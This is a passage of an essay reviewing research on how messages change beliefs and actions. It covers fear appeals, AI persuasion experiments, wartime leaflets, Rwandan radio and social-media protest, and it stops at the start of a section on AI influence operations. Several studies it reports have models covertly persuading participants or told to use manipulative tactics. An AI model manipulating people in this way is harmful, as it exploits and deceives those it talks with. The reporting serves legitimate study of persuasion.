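"Forty places are still free at the town hall on Tuesday evening, and a visit takes half an hour."

Residents learn from the message where and when to go, and that places are still available. The forty unfilled places also suggest that the blood service is short of donors, which may make people more willing to give blood. Removing the number would weaken that appeal but also remove the information that places are available.

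*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (Bullock and Green, 2021) proposes *implicit-mediation analysis*, in which researchers add or remove parts of a treatment and compare the results, instead of testing why the treatment works. For example, some residents could receive only the location and day, others could also learn that places are free, and others could get the full message. The experiment would show how much each addition raises attendance. It wouldn't show whether the number forty worked as an appeal or as information, but someone deciding what the message should contain may not need to know.

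Researchers can also keep the message the same and change what people know beforehand. They could give a random half of residents the location, the day and the number of free places a day before the message. Suppose the full message then raises attendance by 9 points in this half and by 15 in the other. The 9 points can't come from new practical information, since these residents already had it, but they may come from a reminder as well as from persuasion. The 6-point gap is harder to interpret, because it may reflect the value of the information, an interaction between the information and the persuasion, or people already persuaded by the earlier notice.

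The claim that a visit takes half an hour is the hardest part of the message to divide. A resident who believes it may find that the visit fits between work and dinner, and may also find it more appealing because it is short. Any experiment that changes her belief about the duration changes both her ability and her willingness to attend, so there are no separate effects to estimate. Researchers could study willingness alone in people with the whole evening free, and ability alone in committed donors with busy evenings, but the results may not apply to a hesitant resident with little time. Researchers can still report how the message changed her willingness, her knowledge and her attendance, without forcing the three figures to add up.

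## Experiments that measure both belief and action

*Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior* (Leventhal, Singer and Jones, 1965) reports an early experiment close to the four-arm design. The experiment independently varied how much fear a message about tetanus vaccination aroused and whether the message gave people a specific plan for getting the shot or only a general recommendation to get one. It then measured what people thought of the vaccine, whether they intended to get it, and whether they did.

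### Fear, plans and tetanus shots

Fear gave people a better opinion of the vaccine and stronger intentions to get it, but the more frightening message did not lead more of them to get the shot, whereas the specific plan did. Researchers would have picked fear as the effective part of the message if they had only surveyed people, and the plan if they had only counted shots.

The plan did not work by itself. Leventhal and colleagues found that people also needed some fear before they acted, though the amount made no difference. This fits a simple model in which acting requires both willingness and ability. Once people were worried enough to go, more fear changed their answers without making them more likely to go.

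People who got shots were more favourable towards getting them than people who didn't. Attitude and action were related among individuals, although the parts of the message that changed average attitude were different from those that changed how many people got shots.

Leventhal and colleagues concluded that plans influence behaviour and the level of fear does not. In *CTA vs. Not Chi-Square*, Yarnold (2016) argues that their statistical test did not suit the data and missed an interaction between fear and the plan. His own method, which sorts participants into groups with different outcomes, supported the interaction. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a plan that works only on people who are at least somewhat afraid is already an interaction in the sense used for the blood-donation session. Yarnold reanalysed the original results, so his analysis does not count as a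 second experiment.

In *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot*, Roberto, Mongeau and colleagues tested messages about the flu vaccine on college students. They varied both the threat and the information about efficacy, meaning whether the vaccine works and whether the reader can manage to get it. They reported that as few as six studies in nearly 70 years of research on frightening messages had varied both independently, assigned people at random and measured behaviour. The efficacy information improved attitudes and intentions, but neither part of the message changed how many students got vaccinated. In the tetanus experiment, attitudes had responded to fear.

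Reviews of the wider literature mostly cover studies that measured attitudes and intentions. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of frightening messages and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was larger when the message also included efficacy statements. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

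Nickerson and Rogers (2010) found in an election experiment that helping people plan how they would vote raised turnout. A voting plan is hard to classify as persuasion or practical help. Someone who plans to walk to the polling station before work may discover that it opens too late and choose the evening instead, which is practical help. But she has also told another person that she will vote, and may go to keep her word.

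### Signing a petition after talking with AI

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured belief and action after conversations with AI. The participants were 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both experiments. Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Most then talked with a model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group talked with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

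Before and after the conversation, participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it. They could then sign by entering their name and email address on the petition's website, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, the conversation raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 participants in March 2026, it raised the share by 19.7 points. The second experiment used newer models, new prompts and some different petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that models became more persuasive in six months.

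The conversation had smaller effects on other actions. In the first experiment, participants gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation. They could also earn the organisation up to £3 by clicking a button 100 times, and the conversation added only 2.3 clicks. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

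The researchers then checked whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

In the first experiment, a prompt to provide facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasion prompts, but the effects on signing were nearly equal, at 12 and 13 percentage points. Across the 15 combinations, participants' ratings of how much they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support and −0.15 with the effect on signing. The correlations in the second experiment were almost identical.

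In the second experiment, the researchers compared strategies that psychologists had proposed for getting people to act. They report these effects on signing:

| Strategy | What the prompt told the model to do | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the participant plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
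| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to stated intentions to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Supply facts and expert findings about the cause | 16.2 |

The other four strategies appealed to emotion, the participant's sense of who they are, the regret they might feel later, and evidence that individual actions make a difference. Their effects on signing were between those of commitment escalation and information about the issue. Information was the weakest of the eight strategies for signing, although it was among the best for changing attitudes.

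The order of the top three strategies means little. Each strategy had about 1,000 participants, so by a simple calculation, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 4 percentage points between any two. The 2.5-point gap between the combined strategy and planning is within that range. The 5-point gap between planning and information is slightly outside it, and a test of all eight strategies together found that they differed by more than chance would explain. But even the weakest strategy had about two thirds of the strongest one's effect, so most of the effect on signing did not depend on which strategy the model used.

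Part of the effect common to all eight strategies may come from simply asking participants to sign. Every strategy came with the same opening instruction to persuade the participant to sign, while the control group talked about something else. The experiments had no group that was asked to sign without being given an argument.

### Mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared people who already supported the petition with those who didn't. The conversations changed attitudes mainly among non-supporters (persuasion) and behaviour mainly among existing supporters (mobilisation). The researchers had not planned this comparison, but a check suggested that the pattern did not arise merely because supporters already scored too high on the attitude scale to rise much further.

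Mobilisation can explain why attitudes and signatures were uncorrelated across strategies. Suppose half of 1,000 residents support a bus lane and half oppose it. A conversation full of facts raises the opponents' support from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale and leaves the supporters' unchanged. Average support rises by 5 points, but nobody new signs a petition for the bus lane, because a resident at 30 still opposes it. In a second conversation, residents are asked to live up to their values. This changes nobody's opinion but gets 100 of the 500 supporters to sign, which raises the share of signers by 10 percentage points.

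Neither conversation included instructions on how to sign. A strategy can affect attitudes and actions differently even without practical help. It may change some people's attitudes and other people's actions, or it may change opinions too little to alter a decision.

Lin's election experiments seemed to show the opposite, with weaker effects on supporters than on opponents, but many of those supporters may already have intended to vote. The petition was a new request, so people who already agreed with its cause had not necessarily signed it.

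An evaluation that measured only attitudes would miss much of this effect. It would also tend to favour models that explain an issue well to the unconvinced, although a campaign may gain more from a model that can motivate people who already agree. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore argue that studies comparing models, prompts or human persuaders need to measure behaviour if they are meant to predict it.

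### Belief and behaviour in three domains

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief and behaviour in more varied settings. Their 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India, and considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read one-sided information cards. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive the participant or invent information.

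The study recorded a belief as *strengthened* if a participant who was neutral or already leaned toward the model's position moved further in that direction, and as *flipped* if a participant who had leaned the other way crossed the midpoint of the scale.

Participants then made two decisions. In one, they could agree, only in principle, to sign a petition or consult a financial or health adviser. In the other, which seemed to involve their own money, they could donate part of a bonus to a civic group, stake it on the investment plan they had just made, or give some of it up for a trial of the supplement. The civic groups, funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

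The table shows where the conversations had a clear effect compared with the cards:

| Domain | Belief strengthened | Belief flipped | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More often | More often | More often | No clear difference |
| Finance | More often | More often | No clear difference | More often |
| Health | Less often without manipulation instructions | More often with manipulation instructions | No clear difference | No clear difference |

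Beliefs changed in all three domains, but behaviour changed in only two, and in each of those only one of the two decisions clearly changed. In public policy, people became more willing to sign but not clearly more willing to pay. In finance, they staked more money but were not clearly more interested in seeing an adviser. A test that used only one of these decisions could have found an effect on behaviour or none, depending on which one it used.

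Some of the differences between domains come from the cards. They were unusually effective for health, where participants saw them as reviews from other users, so the model had less room to do better. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions.

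The petition measure also depends on belief by design. Participants were offered only a petition that matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if it matched the model's goal. Suppose 100 opponents of a policy talk with the model and another 100 read the cards, and 40 in the first group and 20 in the second change sides. If half of all participants sign whatever petition they are offered, the model's side gets 20 signatures from the first group and 10 from the second. The conversation produces twice as many counted signatures as the cards, although it makes nobody readier to act on an opinion. This increase is a legitimate effect of persuasion, but the petition measure cannot show separately whether the model mobilised people.

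The finance result may partly reflect practical help. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation let people engage more deeply with the technical details than the cards did. A participant who came to understand how the two funds differed might have staked her bonus because she could now judge the investment, because the model had persuaded her, or both. A quiz on the funds would have been easy to add and would have helped distinguish these explanations.

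Telling the model to manipulate changed its behaviour far more than it changed participants' decisions. In the public policy experiments, the model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its responses when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. A judge model that the researchers had checked against human labels counted the cues. The two versions did not differ significantly on any public policy outcome, so a developer who cut manipulative cues by two thirds could not assume that the model's influence on people had fallen by the same amount.

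Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or made the participant doubt their surroundings. No tactic had a significant association with behaviour. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, so the negative associations with belief may be only because the model turned to guilt when a participant resisted. They do not contradict the tetanus study, in which the fear was assigned.

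In public policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than participants elsewhere to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to make both kinds of commitment. This gap between belief and action arose without any practical help. The decisions took much the same form everywhere, and everyone could act with a few clicks. Differences in habits, trust or how people respond to researchers could each produce such a gap.

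### Whether practical help explains the difference

The tetanus study gives some support to the idea that arguments change beliefs and practical help changes behaviour, and the planning prompt did better than the information prompt on petitions. But the petition experiments cannot establish this idea, because they did not vary practical help.

In the petition experiments, the model using the planning prompt was also instructed to persuade. The prompt asks when, where and how a person will act, but participants had hardly any logistics to plan. The form appeared as soon as the conversation ended, for the control group too, and asked for a name and an email address. A participant who told the model "I will sign when the form comes up" was making a small promise rather than overcoming an obstacle. The commitment strategy also tried to obtain such a promise, and the two strategies had almost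 the same effect.

The word "information" can also be misleading here. The prompt that did worst on signing told the model to give facts about the cause, such as evidence on child poverty. Those facts are material for persuasion, which is different from coordination information such as an address or a meeting time. The finding that facts about an issue did not produce extra signatures does not show whether coordination information would have.

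Because everyone can sign in under a minute, practical help can make little difference, and the experiments would have missed its effect even if it is large elsewhere. Persuasion may also have less effect when the action takes more effort, as the clicking task suggests. The same limits apply to the donation experiment against professional canvassers.

Both correlations are imprecise. A simple calculation gives a plausible range of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment, which had 15 data points, and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, which had eight. The true correlation could be moderate in the first case or strong in the second. Each data point is also an estimate. The 15 combinations in the first experiment had roughly 430 participants each, so if their true effects on signing differed by only a few percentage points, chance would hide most of the differences and make any correlation with attitudes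 hard to detect.

The evidence about learning is stronger. The same calculation gives a range of about 0.65 to 0.96 for learning's correlation with attitudes in the first experiment, and −0.6 to 0.4 for its correlation with signing. These ranges do not overlap, and the pattern appeared again in the second experiment, whose analysis the researchers had preregistered. Learning about an issue probably matters more for opinions than for signatures, though it is still unclear what leads people to sign.

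The correlations also compare strategies rather than people. A correlation near zero means that strategies that shifted opinion more did not tend to collect more signatures, but the people who signed may still have been persuaded by the conversation. In the tetanus study, different parts of the message affected attitude and action, yet the people who acted still had more favourable attitudes than those who did not. Participants may need to be persuaded before any strategy can get them to sign, and comparing averages across strategies would not reveal this.

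### The missing help-only group

The petition experiments lack a group that gets practical help without persuasion. The tetanus study tested something close to this, a plan without fear, and found that the plan alone was not enough. No AI experiment described here has done the same. All the prompts in the petition experiments told the model to persuade, and in the study by Akbulut and colleagues the model always had a side to argue for.

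Adding the group to the existing petition experiments would achieve little, because the website already gave people the practical help they needed. The action needs an obstacle that would stop some people. For the bus lane, residents might have to bring a signed paper form to the town hall during office hours. One group would talk with an assistant that argues for the bus lane and never mentions the form. Another would talk with an assistant that explains where to get the form, when the office is open and which bus goes there, but declines to give an opinion on the bus lane. A combined group and a neutral group would complete the four-arm design.

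If the help-only group handed in more forms than the neutral group, and opinions of the bus lane had not changed, practical help would be the most likely explanation. If help had no effect alone but made the arguments more effective, the result would match the tetanus study. If help had no effect either alone or with the arguments, it would seem more likely that planning prompts work because they act as a promise.

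An experiment could also split the planning prompt in two. It could ask some residents when they intend to go to the office and how they will get there, without giving them any facts about it, and give others the opening hours and bus route without asking for a plan. This would separate the commitment from the logistics, though residents who try to make a plan may look up the opening hours themselves. A short quiz on the day would show how many had.

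The teams already doing this work could run such an experiment. Although interactions are hard to detect, a trial as large as the second petition experiment, split equally among the four main groups, would have about an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 6 percentage points. It would be harder to run than a petition study because someone would have to collect the forms at the town hall and match them to the conversations.

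## What studies of propaganda found about belief and coordination

The missing help-only group has a rough historical counterpart. In 1944 and 1945, the Allies sent German soldiers leaflets that attacked the Nazi leadership or explained why Germany was losing, along with practical messages on how to surrender safely. The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz studied how soldiers responded to both kinds of message in a 1948 article. Schramm (1954) reprinted it in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, which began as training material for American government staff.

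### Leaflets and loudspeakers

In a passage quoted in Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016), Shils and Janowitz argue that the German army's tenacity was "sustained only to a very slight extent" by its soldiers' political convictions. They fought mainly out of loyalty to the comrades and junior officers around them. Many fought without expecting to win. In September 1944, more than half of 634 prisoners said that Germany was losing or that they were unsure of the outcome.

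Reading and believing Allied leaflets did not stop them either. In Normandy, up to 90% of prisoners had read the leaflets, yet German resistance there was stiff. Shils and Janowitz also describe 150 prisoners captured in October 1944, of whom 65% had seen leaflets, and most said they believed them. This group had fought obstinately and included few deserters, if any. Forty-two of the men explained what they meant by belief:

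| What the prisoner said | Number of prisoners |
|---|---|
| The leaflets helped him and his comrades surrender | 5 |
| He believed them but could do nothing about it | 7 |
| He believed them but would never desert | 8 |
| Events had proved them right, but this mattered little in battle | 22 |

A survey of belief would have counted all 42 as successes, but only five reported that the leaflets had affected what they did. Seven of the 42 lacked the ability to act and eight lacked the willingness.

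Practical messages seemed to do better, at least with soldiers who were already cut off. Allied teams used loudspeakers to describe the local situation to isolated groups and arrange a ceasefire so they could surrender. One American armoured division reported that its loudspeaker unit took more than 500 prisoners in four days. Shils and Janowitz say that these broadcasts worked by giving instructions "once the wish to surrender was present". Leaflets aimed at larger cut-off units did less well, because those units usually still held together and the Allies could not arrange a ceasefire.

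What prisoners remembered also suggests that survival mattered more to them than politics. The table shows some of the themes recalled by prisoners who remembered at least one:

| Leaflet theme | Late December 1944 (60 prisoners) | Early February 1945 (135 prisoners) |
|---|---|---|
| Good treatment and survival through surrender | 63% | 76% |
| Military news | 15% | 30% |
| Germany's hopeless strategic position | 13% | 26% |
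| Attacks on German leaders | 7% | 8% |

The most memorable theme, however, combined practical help with persuasion. The best-known leaflet was a safe-conduct pass that promised the bearer protection under the Geneva Convention. It gave a soldier something to use when he surrendered, but it also had to convince him that the Allies would keep their promise. Soldiers trusted its official language, and when General Eisenhower's signature was missing from the pass in one sector, soldiers there doubted that it was genuine.

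### What prisoners could not show

These samples include only soldiers who had been captured or had surrendered. They leave out those who read the same leaflets and escaped or fought to the death. If strong Nazis were less likely to become prisoners, the interviews understate how much ideology mattered. Prisoners also had good reasons to play down their politics in front of their captors and to praise the promise of good treatment, which they now depended on.

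Recall is a poor measure of effect, too. A man who had just surrendered would remember a leaflet about surrender whether or not it had influenced him. The loudspeaker results are hard to interpret because the teams worked where German units were already breaking up. Many of those soldiers might have surrendered within days anyway, and there was no similar group without a loudspeaker to compare them with.

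Shils and Janowitz admit that such studies "left much to be desired from the standpoint of scientific rigor". The historian Omer Bartov has since argued that ordinary German soldiers carried strong ideological beliefs into the war, especially in Russia. The prisoner interviews are good evidence that people can believe a message without acting on it, but weaker evidence that ideology mattered little, because lifelong indoctrination could keep a soldier fighting even if he ignored the latest leaflet.

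In another 1948 article, *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action*, Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton proposed three conditions for effective propaganda. These were *monopolisation*, in which nobody broadcasts the opposing view; *canalisation*, in which propaganda steers existing attitudes instead of trying to create new ones; and *supplementation*, in which personal contact reinforces the broadcast. Allied propaganda to German soldiers largely lacked all three, since it competed with Nazi propaganda, attacked existing loyalties, and reached men whose comrades expected them to stay.

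Lazarsfeld and Merton based these conditions on argument rather than on an experiment. Supplementation also covers more than one process. A local organiser who follows up a broadcast may repeat its arguments, tell people where to meet, or show them that somebody else is going.

### Natural experiments

To measure a broadcast's effects, researchers need places that are alike except that only some receive it. They can rarely assign a radio signal at random, but geography or historical accident may make reception close to random. Researchers call this a *natural experiment*.

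Suppose a local radio station urges people to come to a park clean-up, but hills block its signal to some villages. A fairer test of the broadcast's effect compares attendance between villages at the same distance from the transmitter and the same altitude, where only some have a hilltop in the way. Comparing all the villages would be misleading, because those close to the transmitter may also be close to the town and the park. If the hilltop affects attendance only by blocking the signal, the villages behind it act as the control group.

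This method measures real behaviour over a wide area, among people who don't know they are in a study. But researchers can only partly check the assumption about the hill. They can test whether villages with and without a signal have similar populations and roads, for instance, but they can't test every difference. The method also measures the combined effect of everything the station broadcasts. If the station broadcasts arguments and meeting times together, a village receives both or neither.

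### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used this method to study radio incitement during the Rwandan genocide. In 1994, extremists who had taken over Rwanda's government led a genocide in which at least 500,000 members of the country's Tutsi minority died. The radio station RTLM, which members of the same movement had founded, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. An international tribunal later convicted its founders.

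RTLM had two transmitters, and Rwanda is very hilly. Yanagizawa-Drott used maps and radio-engineering software to predict the signal in squares 90 metres across, then calculated what share of each village could receive it. He compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative district, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. Most of the remaining differences in coverage came from hills between the villages and the transmitter, and these differences were unrelated to the village characteristics he could check.

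Nobody counted participants at the time, so he used later prosecutions in local courts. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly by militias, and about 433,000 for less organised violence by ordinary civilians. His main sample covered 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

Full radio coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by 62% to 69%, compared with no coverage. Few villages differed that much in coverage. A more typical difference, of one standard deviation, raised the number by 12% to 13%. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants nationwide, or roughly 10% of the total, to the station.

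He also looked for effects beyond the signal's reach. Militia violence was higher in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres had better coverage, regardless of their own coverage. These spillovers account for about 16,000 of the 22,000 militia members he attributes to the station, and direct reception for about 6,000. He found no spillovers in violence by ordinary civilians.

### Disputes over the Rwandan estimate

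The estimate relies on RTLM coverage and on prosecutions, which are an imperfect record of participation. If the broadcasts led to more deaths in a village, fewer witnesses may have survived to accuse anyone, which would make the measured effect too small. Better access to information might instead have produced more accusations, which would make it too large. As a check that did not rely on court records, Yanagizawa-Drott used a later survey of about 2,400 households and found that mothers in villages with better RTLM coverage had lost more children. The survey did not record when or how the children died.

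A more serious objection is that the study measures RTLM's coverage, not how many people listened. There are no listening figures for each village, and on average only 34% of households in the communes studied owned a radio. This doesn't by itself bias the comparison, since the study estimates the effect of having a signal. But it makes a large effect harder to explain unless people listened together or passed on what they heard.

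The political scientist Scott Straus had reached a more cautious view in 2007, after interviewing more than 200 perpetrators. Yanagizawa-Drott quotes his conclusion that RTLM "catalyzed some key actors" and "coordinated elites", but also reports that most of the men told Straus radio was not the main reason they joined. They described local leaders and groups of young men going through the community to recruit others.

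The two findings can be reconciled. If the 10% estimate is right, nine tenths of participation had other causes, so most perpetrators should say that radio was not their reason. Those affected through spillovers might say the same. A man recruited by a neighbour could truthfully name the neighbour, even if the neighbour had acted because of the radio. Interviews tend to identify the most immediate cause, while the comparison of villages also includes earlier ones. Straus's respondents also had reasons to shift blame, though we might expect a perpetrator who wanted an excuse to blame the radio.

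The recruiting fits Lazarsfeld and Merton's idea of supplementation, and another result fits their idea of monopolisation. RTLM's effect was about half as large where the share of heads of Hutu households with some primary schooling was 6 percentage points higher. The effect was similarly smaller where literacy was higher. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who could read had access to newspapers with other views. He did not vary schooling, so educated communities may also have differed in other ways.

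### What reception alone cannot separate

RTLM tried to make its listeners hate and fear the Tutsi, and it also gave them information. The tribunal found that militias listened to the station and acted on what it broadcast. Either the hate or the information could have raised participation, and the same signal carried both, as when one message both persuades and helps. The prosecution figures also cover the whole genocide, so researchers can't use them to tell whether violence rose after particular broadcasts.

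Radio Rwanda, the government's own station, broadcast less extreme propaganda than RTLM, and its coverage had no detectable effect on prosecutions. This makes it unlikely that radio alone, whatever its content, caused the increase. But listeners also distrusted Radio Rwanda, and it was largely inactive during the first weeks of the genocide, so the comparison can't show which part of RTLM's content made the difference.

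Some of that content does not fit neatly under persuasion or practical help. The station made clear that the government would not punish attacks on Tutsis or the theft of their property, and it threatened Hutus who refused to take part. A listener could become more willing to join because he expected a reward or feared for his life, without hating Tutsis more than before. A survey of attitudes towards Tutsis would not detect this effect, even though it came from a change in his beliefs.

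*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2012), an earlier version of the study, presents a model in which mass media increase collective violence by making coordination easier, in addition to any direct effect of their content. Two later results are consistent with this model. Militia violence did not rise at low levels of coverage but rose sharply once a large share of the village could receive the signal, as one would expect if people joined only when enough others were likely to. The spillovers also affected organised violence but not individual violence.

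Neither result proves that coordination was responsible. The estimates at different levels of coverage are imprecise, and neighbours who all hear the same claims may convince one another more strongly. News and opinions may also travel faster among militia members than among other villagers. Yanagizawa-Drott says measuring these mechanisms separately is beyond the scope of his paper. The study provides strong evidence that the broadcasts increased participation, but only weak evidence of how much of the increase came from changing minds rather than organising people who were already willing.

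### Common knowledge

A broadcast can coordinate people by letting them know what others have heard. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A thousand people can learn the same fact from a private message without it becoming common knowledge, because each may think that few others received the message.

Consider again the supporter who was afraid of standing in the square with only a dozen others. Suppose that, on a scale of her own, attending a large march is worth 2 points to her, attending a tiny one costs her 3, and staying at home is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the march is large, she should go when:

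*2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.6*

A woman deciding whether to join a march may receive the time and place in a private message, put the chance of a large turnout at 40%, and stay at home. If she hears the same announcement on a station that the whole town listens to, she may put the chance at 70% and go. Only her forecast of the turnout differs, and other people's forecasts differ for the same reason.

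The Allies tried something similar on a small scale with a series of leaflets that told German soldiers to ask their comrades how they felt rather than take the Allies' word for anything. According to Shils and Janowitz, the Allies expected a soldier to be readier to give up if he found that others shared his doubts. They do not report whether the leaflets worked, but the example shows that a message can encourage coordination without giving a time or place.

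### Studies that try to separate the two

The most direct test is to keep the message the same and vary whether people know that others have heard it. Eric Arias (2019) did this in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, a study of a radio programme against domestic violence in a Mexican community. He used a field experiment and differences in who could receive the broadcast to compare private with public listening. Public listening should have had an additional effect if the programme worked partly by showing people what their neighbours were learning, rather than only by persuading individuals.

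Arias found no evidence that private listening changed attitudes. Public listening led people to reject violence against women more strongly and to support gender equality more, though it also made them more pessimistic about whether the violence would decline. Of the studies here, this one most clearly separates the effects of belief and coordination, because the content stayed the same. But people who listen together may also pay more attention, talk about the programme afterwards or feel pressure to give the approved answer. The study took place in one community and mainly measured attitudes, so it shows that shared listening can matter, but not how much it affects behaviour.

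Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, studied VK, a Russian social network founded by a student in St Petersburg. By chance, VK spread early to the home towns of people who attended the founder's university at the same time as him. The researchers compared those towns with the home towns of slightly older and younger students at the same university, and found that VK increased protest during the 2011 wave of demonstrations.

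They then looked for signs of how it had done so. Support for the government rose where more people used VK, whereas it should have fallen if VK worked by spreading criticism of the government. Cities whose users were more divided between VK and Facebook also had fewer protests. Critical news could circulate on either network, but people can organise more easily if they are on the same one, so this finding supports the coordination explanation.

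Both tests support the same conclusion, but they don't rule out persuasion. Average support for the government could rise while a small minority became angrier, and a protest needs only a minority. Criticism may also spread less effectively in a divided city, since a post on one network doesn't automatically reach the other. "Coordination" in this study could mean finding out where to meet, expecting a large crowd or wanting friends to see that one took part. The study provides stronger evidence that protests didn't require a change in average opinion than it does about which of these mattered.

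Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, used the same accident of VK's history to study ethnic hate crime. VK increased these crimes only in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong, a pattern that resembles canalisation. To test for coordination, the researchers compared crimes by lone offenders with crimes by groups, which have to organise in a way that one person doesn't. The effect was larger for crimes by groups.

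That test is less decisive than it seems, because persuasion alone can have a larger proportional effect on group acts than on individual ones. Suppose anyone can clear a fallen branch alone, but moving a fallen tree takes two neighbours. If 10% of residents are willing to do such work and willingness is independent, both members of a pair are willing 1% of the time. An appeal that raises willingness to 20% doubles the number of people who will clear a branch, but it quadruples the share of willing pairs to 4%, even though it did nothing to help people find each other.

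Besides making that comparison, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a survey experiment, which indicated that social media had made young and less educated people more xenophobic. Their evidence supports both persuasion and coordination as explanations, but it doesn't reliably show how much each contributed. The Rwandan comparison of militia and individual violence has the same limitation, although the spillovers of militia violence between villages give some further evidence of organisation.

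*The Reach of Radio*, by Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), studies the kind of message that the Allies had used. During the insurgency of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, radio stations encouraged fighters to defect and told them how to do it safely. The researchers compared areas where radio coverage differed because of the terrain, and also compared the same areas over time. The broadcasts increased defections and reduced deaths and attacks on civilians.

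The evidence here that a message can lead fighters to leave is much better than the evidence from the prisoner interviews, because it includes a comparison with places the messages did not reach and doesn't depend on what defectors told their captors. But it does not separate persuasion from practical help, because the broadcasts contained both. A fighter who wanted to go home needed to know where to report and to believe that nobody would harm him there. A study could distinguish the two effects by having some stations broadcast only the reassurance and others only the instructions, though it might be hard to justify withholding either from someone trying to escape.

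### How far the analogy extends to chatbots

These studies measure real behaviour with serious consequences and include people who never heard the message themselves, both of which persuasion experiments with AI mostly miss. In Rwanda, spillovers account for more militia violence than direct reception does. An experiment comparing chatbot users with non-users would miss such spillovers, and if the users influenced the control group, it would also underestimate the chatbot's effect.

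The clearest difference from broadcasting is that a conversation with a chatbot is usually private. A resident who learns from a chatbot that a march starts at noon does not know how many others have asked about it. The chatbot can claim that thousands are coming, but she has less reason to believe it than if she had heard the march announced on a station she knows her neighbours listen to. If people stay home because they fear a small turnout, ten thousand private conversations may bring out fewer of them than one broadcast.

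Common knowledge can still form when people talk to an assistant privately. If people know that an assistant is widely used and gives everyone the same answer, each of them can infer what the others have heard. Users can also post its answers where others will see them, or an organiser can use it to help write an announcement that the whole town hears. In the last case, the announcement creates the common knowledge, so an evaluation of private conversations would not detect it.

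Unlike a broadcast, a chatbot can also respond to each person's obstacles and objections. Seven of the prisoners in October 1944 believed the leaflets but saw no way to act on them. A chatbot can ask a resident what is keeping her from a blood-donation session, find a later slot or a different bus, and answer her objections one by one. For acts that people can do alone, these advantages may make a chatbot more effective than a broadcast with the same content, but none of the historical studies measured anything like them.

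The historical messages also came from, or were backed by, authorities that could carry out what was promised or threatened. Soldiers trusted the safe-conduct pass partly because the British and Americans did treat prisoners well, and RTLM's promises and threats were credible because the new government backed them. A chatbot can't grant an amnesty. Its users might believe a promise about what an authority will do if they see the chatbot as speaking for that authority, but otherwise it can only report what somebody else has promised.

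Finally, the radio studies used places without a signal as their baseline, not web search, and people in those places often had few other sources of news. Someone with a phone can already look up the time of a march, so a chatbot may add little to what she knows, even if the same announcement would have made a large difference to a village with one radio station. The effect sizes from Rwanda or central Africa therefore can't be used to estimate what AI would add.

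## Evidence from AI systems in use

The radio studies compared what people later did in places with and without a signal. Researchers who study AI systems after release rarely have such a comparison. They rely mostly on the traces an operation leaves, and no single organisation holds them all. An AI developer can see what operators asked its model to write. A social media platform can see which accounts posted the result and how many people responded. Outside investigators can look for copied text, shared images and invented authors.

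These traces record the practical work of a campaign, which is producing content, managing accounts and posting. Readers can change their minds without leaving a trace, and those who comment or share may have already agreed with the message.

The traces can also leave doubt about who was responsible. OpenAI found that an X account had posted both a ChatGPT-made cartoon of President Trump and images shared earlier by accounts from another Chinese operation. The company decided that the overlap was not enough to prove a connection.

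### Three influence operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake news sites it traced to a French advertising agency. Both companies rated their cases on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. The ratings are based on where the material appeared and who responded to it, not on whether it convinced anyone.

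| Operation | Main use of the model | Audience found | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
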